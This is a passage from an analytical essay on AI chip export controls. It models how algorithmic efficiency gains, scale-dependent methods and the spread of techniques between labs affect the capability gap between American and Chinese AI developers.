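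The RAND commentary by Lin and Heim followed a week later. It applies the same logic as the paper by Pilz and colleagues, which Heim co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for that paper's model. Lin and Heim point out that if algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the need falls 262,000-fold over twelve years. Even a gain this large is not in itself an argument against the controls if both labs share it, because in the equation it multiplies both labs' compute and leaves the ratio between them equal to the ratio of their chips.

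They also describe controls as imposing "cumulative constraints rather than creating absolute barriers". For example, they argue that DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s if Washington had restricted the H800 sooner. With the same number of chips running for the same time, its effective compute would have been 6.7 times smaller. At the rate of progress that Lin and Heim assume, better algorithms would have taken about 22 months to make up for that. This is a serious delay, but DeepSeek could have shortened it by using more chips or training for longer.

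### Does efficiency make a chip more valuable?

Supporters of the controls often go further and say that better algorithms make chips more valuable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) argues by analogy that if Henry Ford had found a way to make his cars go ten times as far on the same amount of petrol, large oil reserves would have become more valuable.

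If cars become ten times as fuel-efficient, each extra barrel of oil takes them ten times as far. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency also makes each extra chip do ten times as much work, but it may not make that chip add ten times as much capability. On Amodei's curve, a lab with $10 million to spend gains about 0.8 points from an extra $1 million. After the efficiency gain, its $10 million does the work of $100 million and the extra $1 million does the work of $10 million, but going from $100 million to $110 million again adds about 0.8 points. Because the curve is logarithmic, each unit of effective compute now adds a tenth as much capability, which exactly cancels the tenfold increase in the work each chip does.

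Tucker and colleagues concluded that a multiplicative gain raises the value of an additional unit of data, but this is true only if returns diminish more slowly than on a logarithmic curve. If they diminish faster, as they do near a ceiling, an efficiency gain makes the next chip less valuable. The Ford analogy fits best where the output is a quantity, such as the number of answers a company can give its users. In that case, a tenfold gain in inference efficiency makes each chip ten times as productive, and the value of a chip depends on whether anyone wants the additional answers.

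### From a compute ratio to a lag

The logarithmic curve also makes it possible to work out how far behind a lab with fewer chips should be. Suppose capability equals k × ln X, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant, and suppose a leading lab has r times the compute of a follower. If they share the same E, the gap in capability is

k × ln(E × r × C) − k × ln(E × C) = k × ln r

where C is now the follower's compute. E has disappeared from the result, so a shared gain of any size leaves the gap unchanged. If the follower has a private method that makes it m times as efficient as the leader, the gap becomes k × ln(r/m), which is zero only when m equals r. With an eightfold difference in compute, the gap on Amodei's curve is 18 points. A private twofold gain cuts it to 12 and a private fourfold gain to 6, and it takes an eightfold gain to close it. When the leader learns the method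 too, the gap goes back to 18.

The follower can also measure its distance from the leader in time. Let gE be the factor by which shared methods improve each year and gC the factor by which compute grows, for now at the same speed on both sides. Effective compute then grows by a factor of gE × gC every year. To reach the level at which the leader stands today, the follower has to increase its effective compute r-fold. If that takes L years, then (gE × gC)^L = r, and so

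L = ln r / ln(gE × gC)

With r = 8 and gC = 4.1, if methods improve threefold a year (gE = 3), effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year. The lag L is then 2.08 divided by 2.51, or 0.83 years, which is about 10 months. If methods improve sixfold a year, the lag falls to about 8 months. These numbers are illustrative. Estimates of gE vary widely, and 4.1 is near the low end of measured values for gC. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six.

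| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Gap on Amodei's curve (points) | Lag if gE = 3 (months) | Lag if gE = 6 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 8 times | 18 | 9.9 | 7.8 |
| 32 times | 30 | 16.6 | 13.0 |

Faster shared progress therefore shortens the lead in time without narrowing the gap in capability. The follower appears to be catching up when the lead is measured in months, but not when each side's best models are compared on the same day. Both measures are valid, which may explain some of the confusion over whether Chinese labs have been closing in.

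The lag also depends only weakly on the number of chips. A policy that halves a rival's compute adds about three months to the lag, whether the leader previously had two or sixteen times as much compute. Growth in compute matters as much as growth in efficiency. If both labs stopped adding chips and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the lab with eight times the compute would be 23 months ahead, because the follower could advance only as fast as algorithms improved.

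There is some evidence that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. The scale does not use compute or release dates as inputs, yet capability on it rises roughly in a straight line with that logarithm. An eightfold difference in compute corresponds to about 0.35 units, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5. The leading models improve by 0.55 units a year, so an eightfold difference amounts to a lag of 7.6 months.

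This agrees well with the eight months from the formula, but the two figures are not fully independent, because the same data imply that methods improve about sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues also had to estimate the slope from just three families of Llama models, and the lag ranges from about five to nine months depending on which family one uses.

### Ceilings and thresholds

A score capped at 100% cannot keep rising with the logarithm of compute. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Once the leader is near such a ceiling, a new method adds little to its score but still helps everyone behind. Practical usefulness can also reach a ceiling. If a voice-controlled device only needs to understand a fixed set of commands, a model that recognises rarer words does not make it more useful.

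Training loss behaves in a similar way, because it approaches a floor. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a scaling law in which the removable loss, meaning the part above that floor, is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.155. Under this law, a follower with an eighth of the leader's effective compute always has about 38% more removable loss. But if effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year for both, each one's removable loss shrinks by about a third each year, and so does the absolute difference between them.

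So the same two labs stay equally far apart in relative terms and converge in absolute terms. Which gap matters depends on how the models are used. Tucker and colleagues note that raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% increases the expected number of tasks before the first error from 99 to 999, though the change looks trivial on a chart. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers who work with coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. The best and second-best models will end up nearly the same for this engineer, because neither can exceed a 100% success rate. The other engineer wants to hand over ever longer tasks and will keep noticing the difference between the models.

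Ho and colleagues give an idea of how large that difference could be by linking their capability scale to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. By their formula, an eightfold advantage in compute corresponds to tasks about 3.6 times as long. Because this ratio is constant, the gap in hours grows as the models improve. When the follower's model can handle a one-hour task, the leader's can handle one of about 3.6 hours, and when the follower's reaches ten hours, the leader's reaches about 36.

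Beating people at chess requires only a fixed level of capability. A cheap smartphone has long been able to beat the world champion, so the stronger programs that still appear are no more useful for this purpose. Fogelson and colleagues think that several dangerous abilities may be similar, such as reliably reproducing a software vulnerability or guiding a novice through key steps in making a weapon. If a government wants to keep such an ability from a rival, chip controls can only delay the rival by the length of the lag. With the illustrative numbers above, an eightfold difference in compute would mean a delay of 8 to 10 months. Faster progress in algorithms shortens this delay, whoever makes the discoveries. The delay may still be useful if governments use it to prepare defences.

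Amodei has in mind a threshold with the opposite implication. He argued that AI systems can eventually help build better AI systems, so whoever first has very capable ones might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. In terms of the equation, the leader's models would find methods that raise its own E, and the gains would stay private. A ten-month lead would then matter a great deal, whereas it matters little if the follower ends up with the same capabilities. Much of the disagreement about the value of the controls is about which kind of threshold lies ahead.

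### Contests with one winner

In some markets, it matters only who is best. A trading firm whose model is slightly faster than its competitors' can take most of the profit, and a government contract may go to whichever model scores highest. Tucker and colleagues observe that if everyone has the same algorithms, a gain in efficiency does not change the order of the competitors, so it has no effect in a pure winner-takes-all market. A private gain also has no effect there unless it is large enough to put the follower in front. If the leader has eight times as much compute, a private sixfold gain still leaves the follower behind.

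Real contests involve some luck, so the follower occasionally wins. Fogelson and colleagues describe studies of board games such as Hex and Connect Four in which a program's strength rises as a power of its training compute. A player's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two programs' strengths, and therefore only on the ratio of their effective compute. An efficiency gain that both sides share doesn't change the odds, at least until both programs approach perfect play.

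A company can also keep its customers after its technical lead is gone. Pilz and colleagues mention economies of scale and the difficulty of switching away from a model that is built into users' other software. Being first may therefore be worth more than the lag alone suggests. Having more chips also helps a lab whose models are no better than anyone else's, because it can run more copies of them.

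### When one side's compute grows faster

So far we have assumed that both labs add compute at the same rate, which export controls aim to prevent. If their growth rates differ, the formula for the lag still works as long as gC is the leader's growth rate and r is the current ratio, which then changes from year to year.

Suppose shared methods become three times as efficient each year, while the leader's compute grows 4.1-fold and the follower's threefold. If the leader starts with eight times the follower's compute, it has nearly eleven times as much a year later, and the follower's lag grows by about six weeks a year. If the follower cannot add any compute, its lag grows by nearly seven months a year. Its models still get better because the shared methods keep improving, but the gap in capability widens without limit as long as capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. Even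 a follower that expanded its compute fivefold a year against the leader's 4.1-fold would need more than ten years to eliminate an eightfold disadvantage.

Gundlach and colleagues reach a very different conclusion because they measure loss. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader whose spending rises about 3.6-fold a year, while both benefit from the same improvements in chips and algorithms. With their numbers, the difference in loss grows until a little over three years after $1,000 was enough to train the world's best model, then shrinks even though the leader's spending keeps growing exponentially. With an older estimate of how quickly loss falls with compute, the peak comes at about ten years.

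Fogelson and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the earlier paper, later worked out when this convergence happens. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap always goes to zero eventually, even between a developer with a fixed budget and one whose budget grows exponentially. If it has no limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given some mild conditions on its shape). Few familiar measures grow that slowly. Capability that rises with the logarithm of compute grows faster, so in that case the richer developer's lead keeps growing. They conclude that export controls only delay a rival if the kind of performance that matters has a limit, but can maintain a lasting gap if it doesn't.

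There is little evidence on which of these describes real models. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best in a fixed price range, the scores converged remarkably. When they used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive. They also doubted that their model applies to systems trained by reinforcement learning. A model that learns to imitate human text approaches a fixed target, but one that practises on problems can keep acquiring skills that are not in the text. Labs have trained their reasoning models with reinforcement learning since late 2024, so the case for convergence is weaker for these models than it seemed for older ones.

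Either side may also be unable to keep growing, because exponential spending requires revenue to grow with it. If the leader's customers stop paying for better models, its compute will level off and the ratio will fall. The leader may also keep some of its discoveries secret, which has the same effect as more chips. In Fogelson and colleagues' analysis, secrecy postpones convergence on limited measures but does not prevent it, as long as some progress is shared.

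All of these calculations use the same E for small and large training runs, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many gains grow with scale. If so, a method that both labs use multiplies the larger budget by more.

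## How fast algorithms improve, and which gains need scale

The lag between two labs depends partly on how fast shared methods improve. The examples so far have assumed a threefold or sixfold gain each year. Those rates come from published estimates, which span a much wider range. Most of the estimates also don't account for the possibility that gains grow with scale.

### Measuring a compute-equivalent gain

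To measure a compute-equivalent gain, researchers train a model with the old method, record how well it performs, and find how much less compute the new method needs to match that performance.

Researchers usually measure how well a model does by its loss on text it was not trained on. To calculate the loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average over all tokens is the loss, or log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

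Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, trained a small model for 50,000 steps and noted its loss. They then added layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range, and the model reached the same loss after about 27,000 steps. Every step takes the same number of operations, so the gain is the ratio of the two step counts, about 1.84. Models using some other methods never reached the original model's loss. For those, the researchers counted the steps the original model needed to reach the new model's best loss, which gives a gain below one.

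This measure counts operations, not time. FlashAttention rearranges the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data. It saves no arithmetic, so its measured gain in the same experiments was almost exactly 1x, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. DeepSeek's DualPipe and 8-bit numbers also save time rather than operations, so estimates of algorithmic progress mostly omit them, even though a lab short of chips cares about chip-hours.

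The gain may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore treats the gain as a function, f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match the old method with C operations. A single number describes the gain if f is constant, but if f rises with C, the gain is scale-dependent and a number means little without the size of the run.

### Threefold, sixfold or sixtyfold

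The best-known historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which Anson Ho and others published in 2024. They compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and inferred that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the period. Lin and Heim assumed the same pace in their RAND commentary.

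Labs with newer methods usually also had more compute, and because these models were not part of a controlled experiment, it is hard to tell which of the two improved the results. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might shrink the estimated total by about a factor of ten.

In their later work on a single capability scale for AI models, Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two influences. They wrote a model's capability as

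capability = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with the same recipe, so within a generation only compute should make a difference, and this gives the slope k. The researchers then subtracted the effect of compute from the scores of leading models to see how fast b was rising. It rose by 0.297 units a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) each year, or about six.

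The result depends heavily on k. The first two generations of Llama give rates of about five and four, while Llama 3.1 gives about 20. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure least but saw no good reason to leave it out. With statistical error included, the range is one to 50. Leaving out Llama 3.1 would give a rate not much higher than the one from 2024.

Part of the remaining difference arises because the two estimates measure different things. The 2024 estimate is based on how well models predict text, whereas scores on a capability scale also reflect later training, including the reinforcement learning used to produce reasoning models. According to one estimate cited in the MIT paper, the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, though these models also cost more to run.

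The estimated rate is much higher for catching up to a capability that another lab has already reached. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to do this falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The main objection is that the calculation starts from models that used more compute than necessary, because the first lab to reach a capability seldom does so efficiently. If that lab used ten times as much compute as the methods of its day required, a careful imitator could show a tenfold gain without any new ideas. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on the starting model. DeepSeek's V3, for example, shows a far larger saving when compared with Llama 3.1 405B than with Qwen2.5 72B.

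This is a good objection to treating 60 as the pace of discovery. It matters less to a government trying to keep a fixed capability from a rival, because the rival does not have to repeat the leader's waste. The higher rates may be more relevant there, and they suggest that any delay will be short. In a contest over who has the best model, the slower rates are the better guide, because the leader can also stop wasting compute.

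### Taking a language model apart

Hans Gundlach's team at MIT, some of whom also wrote the paper on convergence between rich and poor developers, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They started from the Transformer, the attention-based design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use.

The first experiments were ablations, which replace one part of a system to measure how much worse it gets. The test model had only 3.6 million parameters. Normalising the numbers before each layer instead of after it gave a 1.87-fold gain. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters after each step, gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding each token's position gave a 1.44-fold gain. Several other changes made almost no difference.

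If the gains from individual changes simply multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the network Gundlach's team used to represent the years before 2017. When the team compared the two directly, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Four changes made to the Transformer after 2017 should together have given a 3.55-fold gain but gave only a 1.33-fold gain. The team suggest that the parts of a modern model suit one another, so putting one old part back does more harm than that part did in an older model. The figures are fairly imprecise. Using individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes the gain from 1.33 to 2.7 for the four later changes, and from 7.9 to 5.9 overall.

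Even so, this is a reason for caution about long lists of small improvements. Ten of the 1.2x gains that Amodei describes as routine would multiply to a factor of about six on paper, but they may not produce that gain when combined in one model.

The team could not test everything at this size, so they took estimates from other papers for mixtures of experts (about twofold), better training data (threefold at most) and better ways of cutting text into tokens (1.6-fold). These raise the total gain to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 of the 22,000-fold historical gain unexplained.

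### Two gains that grow with scale

Much of the missing factor may come from the size of the training runs. Before the Transformer, the standard language model was the LSTM, short for long short-term memory, which reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and fitted a curve to each:

removable loss = A × C^(−α)

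More compute can reduce only the loss above a floor, which was put at 1.9. This removable loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent α of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts it by 14% with the LSTM and by 19% with the Transformer.

This small difference widens the gap between the two curves as the loss falls. At a removable loss of 3.4, a poor result, the Transformer is 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At 2.5, it is 29 times as efficient. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of 77, near the 60 that the 2024 paper attributed to the Transformer. Sanderson and colleagues estimated a factor of 20 to 50 by comparing the number of operations that the original Transformer and its rivals needed to reach similar translation scores.

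The other scale-dependent change corrected the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Under the rule that Jared Kaplan, Amodei and others published in 2020, a lab with ten times the compute should make its model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. The correction makes little difference in small runs, but at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level that Gundlach's team take for notable models of 2023, it improves efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

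On the curves, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at that level is a factor of 352, even with the old rule. Changes that do not depend on scale contribute another factor of 2.6. With the Chinchilla correction included, the total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The historical estimate is still 6.5 times larger. Because gains multiply, the team measured each one's share on a logarithmic scale. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the reconstructed total, or 88% together with the Chinchilla correction.

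Small developers also benefit from Transformers, though less than large ones, so the 88% is not the share of gains they miss. The team estimate that, for runs of about 10^16 FLOP, all the methods together might have brought only about a 20-fold gain by 2023, or roughly 1.3-fold a year. Improvements in chips alone would have brought about a 32-fold gain over ten years.

Some of the progress that earlier studies recorded over time may therefore have come from growing budgets. Labs trained larger models each year, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with model size, whether or not anyone had invented anything. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but remains a constant two times as efficient as ordinary Transformers.

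These curves come from small models, so it is uncertain how well they hold at larger scales. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and its training took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The runs of 2023 were some 65,000 times larger. Gundlach's team ran the final experiments in three days on eight V100s, the 2017 chips that American officials had once expected Chinese buyers to fall back on. Even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would be 485-fold if the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were a quarter larger. The team also concedes that few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the difference.

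Kaplan's rule went wrong partly because his team studied small models and extended the pattern to large ones. Gundlach's team arrived at most of the 3,360 the same way. The direction of their result is more credible than its size, since Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper curve for Transformers in speech models in 2021.

### Which methods help a small lab

Sanderson and colleagues wanted to know which methods would still help if export controls kept a country from getting more chips, so they tested several on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two of the methods change the attention mechanism. Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one set of keys and values, and sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens. The researchers expected both to help mainly in larger models.

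| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The methods that Sanderson and colleagues classed as independent of scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The two scale-dependent methods made training less efficient in the smaller model and slightly less efficient in the larger one. The researchers concluded that hardware controls can slow progress but cannot stop it, because some improvements work at any size. They still saw some value in the controls, because the largest gains in their survey of earlier work came from methods that needed scale.

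The table does not fit this account neatly. The combined gain of the "independent" methods fell by half when the model doubled in size, so they may be worth even less in a model of normal size. The result for sparse attention is also puzzling, because in the larger model it reached a lower loss than the unmodified version (3.418 against 3.542), which by the paper's definition should mean a gain above one. The experiment used only two model sizes, and its runs stopped after a twelfth of the usual number of steps, so it can show that some methods do badly in small models but not how their value grows.

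Noam Shazeer invented multi-query attention to make inference cheaper, and in his tests it made generating each token 12 times as fast. A lab with few chips and many users might accept some loss of training efficiency for that speedup.

Neither group ran an experiment on mixture of experts, the method that matters most for DeepSeek. Sanderson and colleagues class it as scale-dependent and put its gain at a factor of seven to eleven, but the eleven comes only from their rough comparison of V3 with Llama 3.1 405B. Gundlach's team, relying mostly on other papers, put the gain in training at no more than a factor of two. An earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters used 40% of the compute of a dense Llama 2 model to match its performance, a gain of 2.5. If the benefit does keep growing with scale, a lab with more chips could gain even more from mixture of experts, V3's largest saving.

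### What ten times the budget adds

The export controls have not kept Chinese labs below the size at which the best methods start to work, which is one way scale-dependent methods could have made the controls more effective. Sanderson and colleagues place the main benefits of mixtures of experts above 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's training run was 37 times that size and about 18 million times the size of the largest run at MIT.

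The other possibility is that both labs can use a method but the larger one gains more from it. The fitted exponents give a rough estimate of how much more. Training a Transformer with C operations works as well as training an LSTM with an amount proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. If one lab has ten times the compute of another and both switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the ratio between them, measured in LSTM compute, grows from 10 to 10^1.39, or about 24. The larger lab's gain from the switch is therefore 2.4 times the smaller lab's. Changing the difference between the exponents by a quarter, as before, gives a factor between 1.8 and 3.4.

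By the same calculation, the step from the early Transformer's exponent of 0.089 to 0.093 favours the larger lab by only 11%, a difference that Gundlach's team consider negligible. For the Chinchilla correction, their formula gives a gain of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and 8.0 at ten times that compute.

| Change that both labs make | Larger lab's gain relative to the smaller lab's, with ten times the compute |
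|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 2.4 times |
| Chinchilla correction, starting from 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.2 times |
| Later changes to the Transformer | 1.1 times |

These figures are extrapolations, and the two large ones are for changes that every serious lab had made by 2023. An American lab and its Chinese rival now both train Transformers, so if the American lab has ten times the chips, it still has ten times the Transformer compute, not 24 times the effective compute.

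The switch from LSTMs to Transformers made that ratio more important. With LSTMs, the smaller lab would have had 17% more removable loss than the larger one, and with Transformers it has 24% more. A scale-dependent gain makes the curve steeper and so makes chips more valuable, unlike a gain that is the same at every scale.

Whether this will happen again depends on the next large invention. The Transformer made the curve steeper, but six years of refinements to it hardly steepened the curve further. Gundlach's team did not study anything after 2023, though they say reinforcement learning and newer mixture-of-experts methods might depend on scale.

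Because some gains depend on scale, a lab that cannot add chips gets only those available at its present size. In the earlier example, the follower with fixed compute fell behind by nearly seven months a year even with the whole threefold improvement in methods. If it could use only a twofold improvement, it would fall behind by nearly nine months a year.

### The fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, figures that leading labs normally keep secret. A base model is the result of pretraining, the long first stage of training in which the model learns to predict text. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

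The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to these numbers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Ordinary scaling laws would predict a slowdown, since each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

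The chart plots loss against time and omits compute, so it does not establish a sevenfold acceleration in algorithms. Raschka would have liked to see the same points plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger runs.

gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, proposes a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of compute available. The steep line would then mostly reflect the company catching up to where it should have been. gw does not claim to know that this is true, but it fits the timing, and the trend is based on one company's models over a few months, which is too little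 data to rule it out.

A fall in loss also does not translate directly into a compute-equivalent gain, because the gain depends on the loss floor. OpenAI's base models were at a loss of roughly 0.9 before the change. Suppose a model's loss starts at 0.88 and falls by 0.156, and assume the MIT exponent of 0.093 applies. The improvement would be worth about eight times the effective compute if the floor is zero, but about 110 times if the floor is 0.44. The floor for OpenAI's code cannot be determined from the published numbers.

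Measures of what finished models can do have not shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a 5 December note in which METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. Two capability indices stayed on their previous trends, and one of them uses the method Ho and colleagues developed. Those indices are the safer guide for estimating how far one lab is behind another.

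### How much the largest run matters

Anthropic answered OpenAI's publication on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and argued that loss alone is a poor measure of progress. Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 rule the Chinchilla team corrected, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

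Some of the progress that loss does not capture comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of the article, gives figures for three OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A lab that judged these models by pretraining loss alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

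A limit of 10^26 FLOP is about 27 times V3's main training run. At the speed and rental price DeepSeek reported, such a run would take 72 million chip-hours and cost about $144 million. The 50,000 Hopper chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek and High-Flyer could do it in two months if all were as fast as an H800. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the Claude figure includes the later stages of training. Reinforcement learning usually gets less useful arithmetic out of each chip-hour, so the real cost was probably higher. Still, a well-funded Chinese lab could carry out such a run.

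A reply in the same discussion points out that "most" allows for exceptions, which may well include the strongest Claude models. Kaplan's statement also covers only released models. It shows that a lab could advance the frontier at least sometimes with less than 10^26 FLOP, but not that the best model of 2026 took less than that.

Llama 3.1 405B used ten times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but did worse on most tests, which weakens the claim that the largest training run wins. If frontier models can now be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, controls that only prevented a Chinese lab from doing the world's largest run would not keep it from building a very good model.

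Josh You of Epoch AI found, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A $144 million training run would be about 1.5% of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments, and training runs that failed or produced models Anthropic has not released. Anthropic's Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

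His figures also affect estimates of algorithmic progress, because if outsiders have overestimated the compute behind Claude models, they have credited chips with improvements that came from methods. By Ho and colleagues' measure, leading models improve as if effective compute grew about 26-fold a year. If chips account for a factor of 4.5, a follower that cannot add chips but learns every method falls another five and a half months behind each year. If chips account for only a factor of two, it falls two and a half months behind. Gains that depend on scale would make it fall behind faster, and nobody has measured either effect well.

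The follower benefits only if it learns the methods. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes that the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, although he cannot see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, some of the best methods of 2026 are still private and belong to a company that also has far more chips than any lab in China.

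## How efficient methods spread between labs

If Anthropic has better methods than its competitors, the competitors will try to learn them. Both arguments about the export controls depend on how long that takes, because a method can offset a rival's larger stock of chips only while it stays private.

### Papers, weights, staff and rediscovery

A detailed paper is the easiest way to learn a method. DeepSeek described nearly all of its methods in papers, and researchers at American universities had already reproduced some of the results for V3 and R1, according to Allen's CSIS report. A survey of DeepSeek's methods, *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), was available by March 2025. American labs once published this much too. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI gave details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

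Open weights are model parameters that anyone may download and run. The files released with them also show how the model works by specifying its layers and type of attention. The journalist Li Na read the configuration file of GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and found parts of designs by both DeepSeek and its competitor Moonshot (李 (2026), in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*). But ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* explains that downloading a model does not let anyone inspect its training data or repeat its training. Open weights therefore spread methods for efficient inference more readily than methods for efficient training.

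Open-weight releases also give other companies a finished model to build on. The American company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it benefited from Moonshot's training without having to learn how Moonshot did it.

Staff who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Pilz and colleagues thought this had become the main way that efficiency gains spread from the leading labs, though they did not support this observation with a count of job moves. Job changes probably matter less between the United States and China than within either country. According to CSIS, DeepSeek's technical team seems to have been trained almost entirely in China, so few of its members would have brought methods from an American employer.

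Labs also discover the same methods independently. Allen writes that American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's innovations and kept quiet about them. A more recent example is the looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once for each token, adding depth without adding parameters. Willison noticed two within a week in November 2026. The American lab Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Mini on the 20th, and Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* dates Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, to the 23rd. Three days is too short to copy the design and train a large model with it, so the labs must have been working on it at the same time, perhaps from the same earlier papers.

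### Latent attention, from May 2024

DeepSeek introduced latent attention, its method of compressing a model's key-value cache, with V2 in May 2024. According to Raschka's summary of the results in the V2 paper, latent attention did slightly better than ordinary attention, while grouped-query attention, a simpler method in which several heads share their keys and values, did worse. Any lab could then read in the paper how latent attention worked and why it might be worth using.

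Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies, and their main example of how quickly methods spread among them is latent attention. In their account, published in Chinese by 虎嗅网 as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), they write that it reached Moonshot's Kimi K2, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Ant Group's Ling 2.5 within about a year. It actually took longer, since Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, 14 months after DeepSeek-V2, and the other two came out in February 2026, after 21 months.

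Part of the delay arises because a lab normally chooses the type of attention before pretraining, so a better one has to wait for the next base model. Z.ai still used grouped-query attention in GLM-4.7, the release before GLM-5. In February 2025, *Towards Economical Inference* presented a way to convert an existing model, but few labs would want to rework a model they are about to replace.

Several Chinese labs adopt a change only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%, according to 虎嗅网. The routine gains of about 1.2x that Amodei describes barely meet that standard, so other labs may never adopt many small improvements, even published ones.

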